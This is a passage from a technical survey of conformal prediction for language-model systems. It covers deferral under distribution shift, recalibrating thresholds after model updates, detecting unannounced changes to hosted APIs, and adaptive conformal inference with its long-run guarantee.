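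Pournaderi analyses a variant that omits the new input's weight. This gives one threshold for all inputs, which is convenient in deployment, but the prediction sets are then full either for every input or for none. They are full for every input when, for instance, the calibration set is too small to certify anything.

A simple fix is to cap the calibration weights but not the new input's weight, since extra weight at infinity can only make the threshold more conservative. If inputs share a threshold, an operator can compare w(x) with the limit separately.

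In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) instead choose bounded weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new ones on average, and compute the threshold from the calibration cases alone. This also removes the full-set signal, but an optional selection step drops new inputs that have little support in the calibration data. However, the user sets a minimum share of inputs to keep, so the method keeps some even if the whole batch is unfamiliar.

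This signal to defer also depends on the shift affecting the inputs. If a new tax rule changes the answers to familiar questions, the weights stay near 1 and the prediction sets stay small. Lawal and colleagues studied a similar problem with an air-quality sensor that they calibrated before December and tested in winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the old range on any one feature, but cold weather and ageing had changed the relation between the sensor's response and the carbon monoxide level. The eleven methods that always gave an interval had coverage between 71% and 92%. The weighted method abstained on 68% of the readings and had 95% coverage on the rest, though this coverage was not guaranteed.

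Finally, the system must defer when the prediction set contains every possible answer, rather than return the model's top answer with the set attached as a warning. An infinite threshold is also easy to mishandle in code. Raising the threshold for a prediction set makes the system more cautious, but raising the uncertainty threshold that triggers deferral makes it less cautious. If software passes infinity to the rule "act if uncertainty is below the threshold", it will act on the inputs it should defer.

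### Telling the causes of large sets apart

Not every large or full set means that the input is unfamiliar, and the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The threshold is infinite for this input but finite for most others | Deferring now, and labelling similar inputs for later |
| Too few calibration cases | The threshold is infinite even for many ordinary inputs | More labelled cases, or a higher target error rate |
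| Ambiguous question | The threshold is finite, but many answers score below it | More information about this particular case |

The weighted method can abstain because it has too few calibration cases rather than because an input is unfamiliar. In a dataset on the water resistance of yachts, Lawal and colleagues found that it abstained on 31% of inputs even with no shift. The effective sample size was 19, and at α = 0.05 even an unweighted calibration set needs at least 19 cases to give a finite threshold. Under a mild shift with full overlap between old and new inputs, the effective size fell to 7 and abstention rose to 76%. In the four datasets with an effective size above 120, abstention was at most 1%.

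More accurate weights would not have reduced abstention. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the exact ratio under the mild shift, the method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* reports similar behaviour from its own method, which certifies no threshold when the effective sample size is about 7.

The shortage is worse if the operator wants a guarantee for a whole batch of new cases at once. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) finds that directly extending weighted conformal prediction to batches gives sets too wide to be useful unless the calibration cases far outnumber the batch.

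Repeated measurements can hide a shortage of independent calibration data. A thousand readings from ten engines provide much less information about a new engine than a thousand readings from different engines would, but they add just as much to W and so raise the limit for a full set. When Lawal and colleagues split their jet-engine data by reading instead of by engine, readings from the same engine ended up in both the training and the calibration data. Split conformal prediction's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, even without a shift in operating conditions.

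A system facing an ambiguous question can ask the user to clarify it instead of deferring. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) shows that extra information about an input reduces the average set size by an amount that approximates a measure of information gain, apart from errors due to the model and the calibration sample. In one of the paper's illustrations, the extra information is the detail missing from a low-resolution image. Clarification does not help while the threshold is infinite, because every answer still falls below it. Adding input features may even make the problem worse by giving the old and new data more ways to differ.

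### Comparison with out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a new input differs from earlier ones, and the system defers if the difference is too large. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026), which predicts how fast a language model will run on different graphics processors, combines such a check with ordinary conformal intervals. It stores the range of its training data along seven dimensions and flags any request outside that range.

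The researchers tested the range check on five configurations with a larger model, longer inputs or more simultaneous requests than the training data contained. Prediction errors rose from about 6% to between 24% and 46%. The prediction intervals had a coverage target of 80%, but none of the five contained the measured speed. The range check flagged all five configurations. Five cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the test was easy for the range check because the researchers had chosen configurations outside the range.

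A likelihood ratio measures how much more or less common an input has become since calibration, not how unfamiliar it is. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of some strange type, both before and after deployment. Its weight is 1, so it never causes a full set, even though a calibration set of 100 cases almost certainly contains nothing like it. Such inputs are too rare to affect average coverage, but if a single mistake on one could do serious harm, the operator needs a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Conversely, a known type that used to be rare can become common enough to produce full sets, while a detector that has seen examples of it may not flag it.

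Estimating a likelihood ratio requires a sample of new inputs, whereas a novelty detector can be used from the first input after deployment. However, the user of a detector has to choose a cut-off, while the threshold at which a prediction set becomes full follows from α. Conformal novelty detection ranks the new input by strangeness among the calibration inputs. This can limit false alarms to, say, 1% of familiar inputs, but it does not limit the error rate on the inputs that pass.

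An operator can defer if either signal is triggered. The additional deferrals cannot raise the probability that the system answers and is wrong, but they may raise selective risk, which is the error rate among the inputs it answers.

### The cost of deferring on everything new

In their hardest test, Lawal and colleagues found that the weighted method abstained on an average of 85% of inputs across all seven datasets. Those cases still need a decision, so they recommend planning for a conservative default, human review or a new measurement, and reporting the abstention rate as an operating cost. If unfamiliar questions about a new product make up 20% of a support system's traffic, deferring on all of them sends at least that share of questions to human staff.

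When the shift is mild, deferring on unfamiliar inputs somewhat improves coverage on the rest. On six datasets, unweighted intervals had an average coverage of 91%, and 83% in the worst subgroup. The weighted method had an average coverage of 95%, and 92% in the worst subgroup, on the inputs that were not deferred.

Full sets also flatter the coverage figure, because they count as correct. If half the sets are full, a 5% error rate overall is compatible with a 10% error rate among the finite sets. (With exact weights, full sets for types entirely absent from the calibration distribution do not cause this problem, because the guarantee then holds separately for the familiar inputs.)

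A few labels from inputs of a new type can be enough to end the full sets. Suppose half of all new inputs are of a type absent from the 100 old calibration cases, and α = 0.1. The operator labels some of these inputs and adds them to the calibration set. With four labels, each input of the new type has a weight of 13, above the limit of 11.6, so its set is still full. With five, the weight falls to 10.5 and the limit is 11.7, so the threshold becomes finite.

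However, five labels are too few to estimate the error rate on the new type accurately. If the new type's nonconformity scores are higher than the old ones, the threshold for these inputs is the highest of the five new scores. The prediction sets then miss the true answer for one in six inputs of the new type on average, and there is an 8% chance that they miss it for more than 40%. The full-set signal thus disappears long before the system is reliable on the new inputs.

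The operator can avoid this by continuing to defer until there are enough labels to set a separate threshold, as long as whoever handles the deferred cases records the correct answers. If the threshold is the highest score among 29 independent labelled cases of the new type, the chance that the error rate on this type exceeds 10% is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%.

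## Thresholds that stop being valid when the language model is updated

A deferral threshold is a point on one model's scale of scores. When someone updates the model, the same question with the same correct answer gets a new score, so the old threshold divides the cases differently. Reweighting the old scores cannot correct this because the inputs have not changed. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the weighted scores give the same threshold as before.

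Suppose a model assigns 30% to the correct one of two answers, and the threshold admits every answer with a probability of at least 30%. An update then sharpens the model's probabilities by squaring the odds, which is equivalent to halving the temperature (a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its probability). The odds of the correct answer fall from 3:7 to 9:49 and its probability drops to 15.5%, so the prediction set no longer contains it. The model's accuracy is unchanged because it still ranks the same answer highest. The update also affects a system that acts when the model's confidence is at least 80%, because the system now acts in cases where the old model was only 67% confident.

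Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, showed that thresholds can lose much of their coverage even if nobody retrains the model. They ran eight models with up to 7 billion parameters under twelve settings, which combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. In one test, the models answered MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Thresholds calibrated under the same settings had 90.2% coverage, against a target of 90%. Thresholds calibrated under the other eleven settings had 63.9% coverage on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Nine of those eleven settings used a higher temperature, so temperature probably accounts for most of the average loss.

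On DBpedia-14, a text classification dataset, coverage under mismatched settings averaged 79.5% for one model and 94.6% for another, so no fixed correction would have worked.

If the operator does not know which settings will be in use, they can calibrate a threshold for each possible setting and deploy the most cautious one. This restored the target in nearly every test, but it made the prediction sets larger and protects only against the settings that were calibrated for.

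Changing the prompt can also make a threshold invalid. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Böhm and colleagues (2026) took a threshold set on one prompt template, with a 10% selective-risk target, and applied it to other templates. With a more formal template, the selective risk was 7.8% and recalibration made no difference. With a template that asked the model to reason first, the old threshold let through too many errors, and recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples lowered the risk to 6.7%.

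### Coverage lost during fine-tuning

Retraining changes the scores less predictably than a new temperature does. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) set thresholds for 90% coverage on five open models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on one task after another without changing the thresholds, and repeated this for eight task sequences. Seven consisted of classification or multiple-choice tasks, such as language-understanding tests, legal and medical questions, and news topics. The eighth involved writing code, where prediction sets are hard to define, so the researchers treated it as exploratory.

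On the seven classification sequences, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 5.4. In the most extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B dropped from 92% to 61% over five tasks, but its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value, so a team that tested only accuracy after each update would have noticed very little change.

The two largest models lost the most coverage. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models produce sharper probabilities, so a small change in the weights moves the scores further. But the pattern is not consistent, because the smallest model lost more coverage than the two next in size.

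In one run with Pythia-1.4B, coverage changed erratically between updates. The threshold for MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, initially gave 87% coverage. Training on an unrelated sentiment task cut this to 34%, while accuracy changed by two points. After each of the next five training steps, coverage was 70%, 67%, 97%, 80% and 100%. A threshold that isn't recalibrated can therefore be far too permissive after one update and too cautious after another.

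The evidence from this run also has two weaknesses. First, the original model got 30% of the MNLI cases right, while guessing among three labels gives about 33%. It scored 39% and 49% on two other tasks, which have two labels each. Accuracy that starts at or below chance can hardly fall, so these tasks do not show that coverage is more fragile than accuracy. Second, average coverage over the six tasks was 93% at the end of this run, but the paper's summary reports an average loss of 15 points over three runs with the same model and sequence. The paper does not explain the difference.

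To find out why coverage changed, Shihab and colleagues compared the distribution of nonconformity scores before and after each training step in the Pythia-1.4B experiment. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). This distance explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

The first figure is less surprising than it looks. Coverage at a fixed threshold is the share of true answers with scores at or below it, so a change in coverage is the gap between the two cumulative score distributions at that threshold, which can never exceed the largest gap between them. The comparison does confirm that accuracy is a poor proxy for coverage, but an operator with the labelled cases needed to measure the largest gap could use them to recalibrate instead.

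Training methods designed to prevent forgetting do not solve the problem either. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them on Llama-3 8B, using a sequence that mixed several kinds of shift. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 8.3 points and coverage by 33.1 points. With the best method for accuracy, which kept retraining on 5% of the old data, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8.

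### Calibration replay and separate thresholds for each task

Shihab and colleagues propose calibration replay as a remedy. For each task, the operator stores some labelled cases and never trains on them. After every update, the operator rescores all the stored cases with the new model and computes a new split conformal threshold for each task. The correct answers stay the same, so the operator needs no new labels. The usual guarantee then holds for each task because the new model has not trained on the stored cases or the next one, so they remain exchangeable.

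On the mixed sequence, they compared this with simpler kinds of recalibration for Llama-3 8B:

| Recalibration after the updates | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold, from the latest task's cases | 12.8 |
| Temperature refitted for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks' stored cases | 5.6 |
| One threshold per task, 200 stored cases each | 1.8 |
| One threshold per task, 1,000 fresh cases each | 1.1 |

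As in the routine/rare example, the pooled threshold guarantees coverage only for the mixture of tasks. Coverage on a single task can fall short by as much as the total variation distance between that task's distribution and the mixture.

With separate thresholds, the loss fell from 4.8 points with 50 stored cases per task to 2.9 with 100 and 0.6 with 1,000. Since split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average at all these sizes, the losses probably reflect random variation between calibration sets. For a single threshold, the formula for training-conditional coverage gives a standard deviation of 4.2 points with 50 cases and 2.1 with 200.

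A threshold that works on one task can fail on a similar one. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) had twelve versions of open models estimate the probability that their own answers were correct, and calibrated these estimates on TriviaQA. The models were to answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded 75%. On PopQA, another set of short factual questions, they answered 29% of the time and scored worse than if they had never answered. When the estimates were calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious.

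Like all group-specific thresholds, these require a known task and enough labelled cases. The experiments also do not establish how well the method works beyond classification or on models with more than 8 billion parameters. In the code-writing sequence, recalibration reduced the loss for Llama-3 8B from 25 points to 2. However, performance there was measured by whether at least one of a set of sampled programs passed its tests, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

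### Later training stages and new releases

Developers usually update a model with more than one kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in the preference training that often follows, it learns to produce answers that people or other models prefer. Moon compared the two stages in four open training recipes for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions.

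In all four recipes, preference training made the models more overconfident. The gap between the average probability of the chosen option and the accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy changed by half a point. A confidence threshold set after supervised fine-tuning would therefore accept more answers after preference training, although the model had hardly improved.

Most of this change was a sharpening of the probabilities, as in the two-answer example. After Moon fitted a temperature to each stage, the calibration error was nearly the same before and after preference training, as was the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. This is encouraging for recalibration, because the models' probabilities still contained the information needed to separate good answers from bad ones. However, the four recipes are related, and their preference data come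 from only two lineages.

An operator also cannot assume that a newer release is better calibrated to a given use. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared how well three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed with human survey data. Across 14 pairs of questions, the two older releases got the direction of the relationship right for 13 pairs and the newest for 10. The sample is tiny and the paper did not study conformal thresholds, but the result gives no reason to skip rechecking the threshold after an update.

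### SHIFT-JEV

Calibration replay controls coverage, but a system that defers also needs control of selective risk. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a deferral threshold with rules for accepting and recertifying updates. It works with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible intents of a customer's message. A small regression model estimates the risk of error from several signals, including the top option's probability and its margin over the second option. Learn-then-Test certifies a threshold on that estimate.

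The researchers first tested the thresholds without further updates, in nine environments that differed from the calibration data. Some had new subjects or a different mix of classes, while others had reworded or reordered options. Three training runs per environment gave 27 tests for each of two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A test counted as a violation if the selective risk exceeded the 10% target.

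| Rule for answering | Violations, 0.6B | Violations, 4B | Answer rate, 0.6B | Answer rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set contains one option | 14 | 9 | 54% | 74% |
| Certified threshold on top probability | 15 | 5 | 43% | 56% |
| Certified threshold on learned uncertainty score | 5 | 3 | 38% | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 6 | 33% | 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 2 | 33% | 53% |

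The conformal sets did badly partly because they do not control selective risk. The other rules control it, but only on data similar to the calibration data. Every rule with a useful answer rate had some violations.

The last rule in the table certifies one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately shifted data, then applies the stricter one everywhere. It had the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found it only when they analysed the results afterwards. At a target of 5%, full SHIFT-JEV had no violations because it deferred on every shifted case with the smaller model and on nearly every one with the larger.

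When labelled data arrive from a new environment, SHIFT-JEV fine-tunes the model and checks the result with an update gate. On 80 held-out cases, the gate counts how often only the new model is right and how often only the old one is. It accepts the update if a sign test on these counts gives a p-value below 0.10 for an improvement and accuracy on earlier environments falls by no more than five points. Otherwise, SHIFT-JEV keeps the old model.

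With the smaller model, the gate accepted all the useful updates and rejected a control update on data with nothing new. With the larger model, it rejected updates that raised accuracy on financial news by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 cases were too few to confirm such gains. For example, if only the new model is right on seven cases and only the old model is right on three, accuracy rises by five points, but the p-value is 0.17.

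The gate tests only accuracy, so passing it does not make the old threshold valid. SHIFT-JEV therefore certifies a new threshold for each environment on another 160 held-out cases. On customer requests that included many outside the listed intents, the smaller model then answered 44.5% of cases with a selective risk of 4.5%, and the larger model answered 67% with a selective risk of 3.5%. On banking questions with 77 possible intents, SHIFT-JEV could not certify a threshold for either model, so both deferred on every case.

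The results were worse on financial news, where the larger model answered 22 of 300 cases and got six wrong. That would be unlikely if its true selective risk were 10%. On the original tasks, the smaller model had a selective risk of 11.6%, but that is about four errors above the target in 258 answers and could easily be chance. These figures come from a single run, and Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 cases fragile.

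To certify a selective risk of 10% with 90% confidence, the operator needs at least 22 answered cases with no errors, or 38 with one. A strict threshold may accept fewer than 22 of the 160 cases, while a looser one accepts more errors.

### What to redo after an update

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Fix the complete configuration, including the weights, numerical precision, temperature and prompt.
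2. Run the stored inputs through the new configuration and compute new scores. For multiple-choice tasks, the stored correct answers are enough. If the system writes free text, someone has to grade the new answers, because a record that the old model answered correctly does not show that the new one did.
3. Use one part of the cases to refit the temperature and any learned risk score, and to choose candidate thresholds for each task.
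4. Certify those thresholds on the other part. If none passes for a task, defer every case of that task.
5. Deploy the new model and its thresholds together.

During a gradual rollout, both versions may serve requests at the same time, so each request needs the threshold of the version that handles it. If the operator cannot tell which version that is, the approach of Doula and Mühlhäuser applies, and the more cautious of the two thresholds is safe for both.

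Recertification can fail simply for lack of data. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives an example with 82 calibration cases, too few for its target error rate of 1%, which requires at least 99.

### When stored cases go stale

Rescoring stored cases after an update assumes that they still resemble new ones. If the mix of inputs has changed since the operator collected the cases, the new scores need likelihood-ratio weights. If a new tax rule has changed the correct answers, someone has to correct the labels before rescoring.

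Stored cases can also leak into the new model's training data. The model then does better on them than on new cases, so the resulting threshold allows too many errors. Suppose 100 of 200 stored cases have leaked and the new model gives all their true answers low nonconformity scores. For a 10% target, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, which is the 81st smallest among the 100 clean cases. The expected error rate on new cases is then 1 − 81/101, or about 20%. Shihab and colleagues prevent this by keeping the stored cases out of training, but users of a hosted model usually cannot check what its developer trained on.

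As with any calibration set, a team cannot use the same stored cases both to choose between updates and to calibrate the chosen one. A gate like that of SHIFT-JEV therefore uses one set of cases to accept the update and another to certify the threshold. If the certification cases influence a later round of training, the team can no longer use them to certify a threshold.

When an agent works in several steps, its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. An updated agent may act differently and therefore receive different inputs, so the old inputs may be unsuitable for recalibration even if they are correctly labelled. The operator has to rerun whole tasks from the start. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents* describes recalibration on fresh data from the updated agent as the standard remedy.

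### Unannounced changes to hosted models

All of this assumes that the operator knows about the update. Many operators use a language model hosted by another company, which can change the model behind a fixed name without notice.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 LLM API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only jumps that were large relative to each endpoint's normal variation.

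The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. The study detected none at OpenAI, but with 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, a true rate of about 0.4 changes per year is still compatible with that. The researchers name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

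Most endpoints do not reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for prompts that make two first tokens almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, the model alternates between the two, and even a tiny change in its weights can break the tie. The researchers checked 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, a public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

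Some changes are accidents that the provider doesn't notice at first. The same paper mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Neither monitoring study measured how much the changes affected coverage or selective risk, and a tiny change in the weights may leave a threshold valid. Such a check is still a cheap signal to rescore the stored cases. The tied-prompt method would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year with hourly queries.

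Documentation cannot currently replace such checks. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documents of 13 model developers and hosting companies. None let a reader both trace a published safety evaluation to the exact version in service and learn which changes would trigger a new evaluation. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on hosted models publish a small set of test prompts with their results, so that others can detect later changes. An operator could store a similar set with each threshold, along with the model's responses at calibration.

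## Adaptive conformal inference and the long-run average guarantee

An operator often cannot tell what has changed, or when. A vendor may replace a model without notice, and a new tax rule can change the correct answers while the questions look the same. But if the correct answer to each case arrives soon after the prediction, the operator can adjust the threshold in response to errors, whatever their cause. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) turns this idea into a simple rule with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data.

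### The update

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps the target error rate α fixed and varies a second number, the working level α(t), from round to round. In round t, the threshold is the 1 − α(t) quantile of the calibration scores, so a lower level means a higher threshold and a larger prediction set. Once the correct answer arrives, err(t) is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The level for the next round is

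α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where the step size γ is a small positive number. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a success raises the level by 0.0005 and an error lowers it by 0.0045. One error therefore offsets nine successes, and the level holds steady on average only if one round in ten is an error.

With 1,000 calibration scores, the first five rounds might look like this:

| Round | Level α(t) | Threshold | Outcome | Next level |
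|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900th smallest score | Success | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 900th | Success | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 899th | Error | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 904th | Error | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 908th | Success | 0.0925 |

The level can also fall below 0, where the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every possible outcome, or rise above 1, where the set is empty.

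### Why the average error approaches the target

The proof takes three steps:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Once it is below 0, the set is full and cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. A single update moves it by less than γ, so it can never fall below −γ. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, which pushes the level back down.
2. Adding up all the updates gives α(T+1) − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of errors), where α₁ is the starting level. The number of errors therefore differs from the target number, αT, by exactly (α₁ − α(T+1))/γ.
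3. By step 1, the level can have moved by at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ. Dividing by γ and by T gives the bound

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 1,000 rounds the bound is still 0.18, and it reaches 0.01 only after about 18,100 rounds.

These figures overstate how many excess errors are possible, because the bound also covers having too few errors. Starting from 0.1, the level can rise by at most 0.905 and fall by at most 0.105. The number of errors can never exceed the target by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21, so there can be at most 121 errors in the first 1,000 rounds. The figure of 181 is the largest possible shortfall in errors, which occurs when the prediction sets are much too cautious.

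Since the equation in step 2 is exact, the operator can also calculate the error count from the current level. If the level is 0.06 after 1,000 rounds, it has fallen by 0.04, so there have been 0.04/0.005 = 8 more errors than the target of 100.

### What the average leaves open

The proof uses no property of the data or the model, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs and answers or a vendor swaps the model between rounds. The operator does not need to know likelihood ratios or notice the change.

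For the same reason, the guarantee is very weak, since it also holds for a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a broken model gives every candidate answer the same score, so that the prediction set is always either full or empty. Starting from a level of 0.1, ACI issues full sets for about 1,800 rounds while the level climbs to 1. After that, it issues one empty set for every nine full ones. The long-run error rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but none of the sets is informative, and a system that answers only when the set has exactly one option would defer every time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes more generally that controlling long-run coverage does not by itself exclude such vacuous solutions.

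The long-run average guarantee applies to the total number of errors over many rounds, not to any single round, whereas the guarantee of split conformal prediction applies to the next case. Like marginal coverage, the long-run guarantee can hold even when a small group of cases has a high error rate, and it does not directly limit selective risk.

Coverage can also be poor for a while without much effect on the average. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, applied ACI with γ = 0.005 to forecasts of electricity prices in New South Wales for April 2026. Across about 2,400 intervals at each of four forecast horizons, coverage was between 89.8% and 90.0%, almost equal to the 90% target. Over windows of 100 intervals, or 25 hours, it varied appreciably. The overall figure does not show that ACI was needed, because split conformal prediction had 90.5% coverage with slightly narrower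 intervals on average.

### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of stock prices, which they measured as the square of each day's return. They forecast each day's volatility with GARCH(1,1), a standard model of changing volatility, using the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years. The nonconformity score was the forecast error divided by the forecast. The threshold was a quantile of the last 1,250 scores, with a coverage target of 90% and γ = 0.005.

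The experiment compared ACI with an otherwise identical method that kept the level fixed at 0.1. Because both methods refitted the model and updated the calibration scores every day, the experiment shows what ACI adds to ordinary rolling recalibration.

With ACI, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, within the range that independent errors with a probability of 10% would produce. With the fixed level, it strayed far from the target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The main figure shows only four of the 12 stocks and indices that Gibbs and Candès examined, and they chose these four because the fixed level clearly failed on them. The four plots are good evidence that ACI can correct such failures, but they do not show how often a fixed level fails. ACI also did well on the other eight, which appear in the appendix.

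Two years is also a long window. If the intervals missed on all 20 trading days of one month, coverage over the 500-day window containing that month would fall by less than four percentage points.

The choice of score also mattered. When Gibbs and Candès used the raw forecast error without dividing by the forecast, ACI's coverage swung much further from 90%. Raw errors grow whenever the market becomes more volatile, so the right threshold keeps moving and ACI must keep adjusting. Dividing by the forecast removes most of that movement in advance.

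In their second test, they predicted Joe Biden's vote total in each of about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate how results arrive on election night. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while ACI kept it near 90% over windows of 300 counties.

### Choosing the step size

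A large step size lets ACI react quickly to a shift but makes it overreact to chance errors. The table shows the trade-off for α = α₁ = 0.1. Its last two columns assume that a level of, say, 0.08 produces errors in about 8% of rounds, which is roughly true if the calibration scores resemble the new ones.

| Step size γ | Bound after 1,000 rounds | Most errors above target | Rounds to close half the gap after a small shift | Typical fluctuation of the error rate on stable data |
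|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.8 (no information) | 201 | about 1,400 | 0.5 points |
| 0.005 | 0.18 | 21 | about 140 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 3 | about 14 | 5 points |

The guarantee becomes tighter as the step size γ grows. With γ = 1 the bound is only 1.9/T, but a single error in the first round lowers the level to −0.8 and makes the next eight prediction sets full.

Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of γ = 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels and still adapted to the shifts in their data. They also analysed a model in which the environment switches randomly between states, each with its own ideal level. Their bound on the error in a typical round is smallest when γ is the square root of twice the ideal level's average movement per round. By this formula, a step size of 0.005 suits an ideal level that moves by a total of about 0.0125 over 1,000 rounds. Nobody can observe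 the ideal level, so the formula can't give an exact value for γ, but it does indicate how γ should grow with the speed of the shift.

Later methods avoid having to pick a single step size. AgACI, from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), runs ACI with several step sizes at once and averages their intervals, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) prefers DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès, because it also has a proven limit on how much worse it can do than the best fixed step size.

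### Moving the threshold directly

The same rule can act on the score threshold q(t) itself, without a level or a set of calibration scores:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α).

An error now raises the threshold and a success lowers it. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same argument as before to prove a bound of (B + η)/(ηT) for scores between 0 and B. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size η of 0.05, the bound is 21/T.

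This version, known as quantile tracking, changes the threshold more smoothly than the original, in which the threshold jumps from the highest calibration score to infinity when the level drops below 0. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) compared the two on forecasts of Amazon's share price. With large step sizes, both kept coverage very close to 90%, but the original did so by frequently issuing infinite intervals.

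Unlike ACI, quantile tracking needs bounded scores, although the operator does not have to know the bound. Its step size must also suit the scale of the scores, and the researchers usually set it to a tenth of the highest recent score. ACI's levels have the same scale whatever the score, so its guarantee holds even for unbounded scores.

### Step sizes that shrink over time

With a fixed step size, the threshold never settles, even if the data are perfectly stable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that on independent draws from one distribution, the probability of coverage returns to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. (This may be extremely rare when the steps are small.)

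Adaptive conformal inference can also use a step size that shrinks over time, for example η(t) = t^(−0.6). Under mild conditions, the threshold then converges to the correct quantile if the data are stable, so coverage approaches 1 − α in each round as well as on average. For arbitrary data, the long-run guarantee still holds but is weaker than with a fixed step size. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between average coverage and 1 − α after T rounds is at most 2/T^0.4. This bound is 0.13 after 1,000 rounds and takes about 566,000 rounds to reach 0.01. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when the long-run constraint is tight.

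The 2024 paper compared these shrinking steps with a fixed step of 0.05 on electricity demand, which shifted over time, and on shuffled images, which did not. Long-run coverage was indistinguishable between the two methods. The probability of coverage in each round, estimated on held-out data, was much steadier with shrinking steps, but coverage over windows of 1,000 rounds was steadier with the fixed step. The fixed step overcorrects after a chance cluster of errors by producing very large sets, which evens out the error count without making any single set more reliable.

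Small steps make the threshold slow to adapt when a shift comes late. By round 10,000, the step size in this example is 0.004, so an error raises the threshold by less than 0.004. The operator can reset the step size to a larger value after a suspected shift. The long-run error still converges to the target if resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast between resets.

### Conformal PID control

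Quantile tracking reacts only to the latest error. Engineers have long used PID controllers, which combine proportional, integral and derivative corrections, to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani build a conformal version in which quantile tracking is the proportional part.

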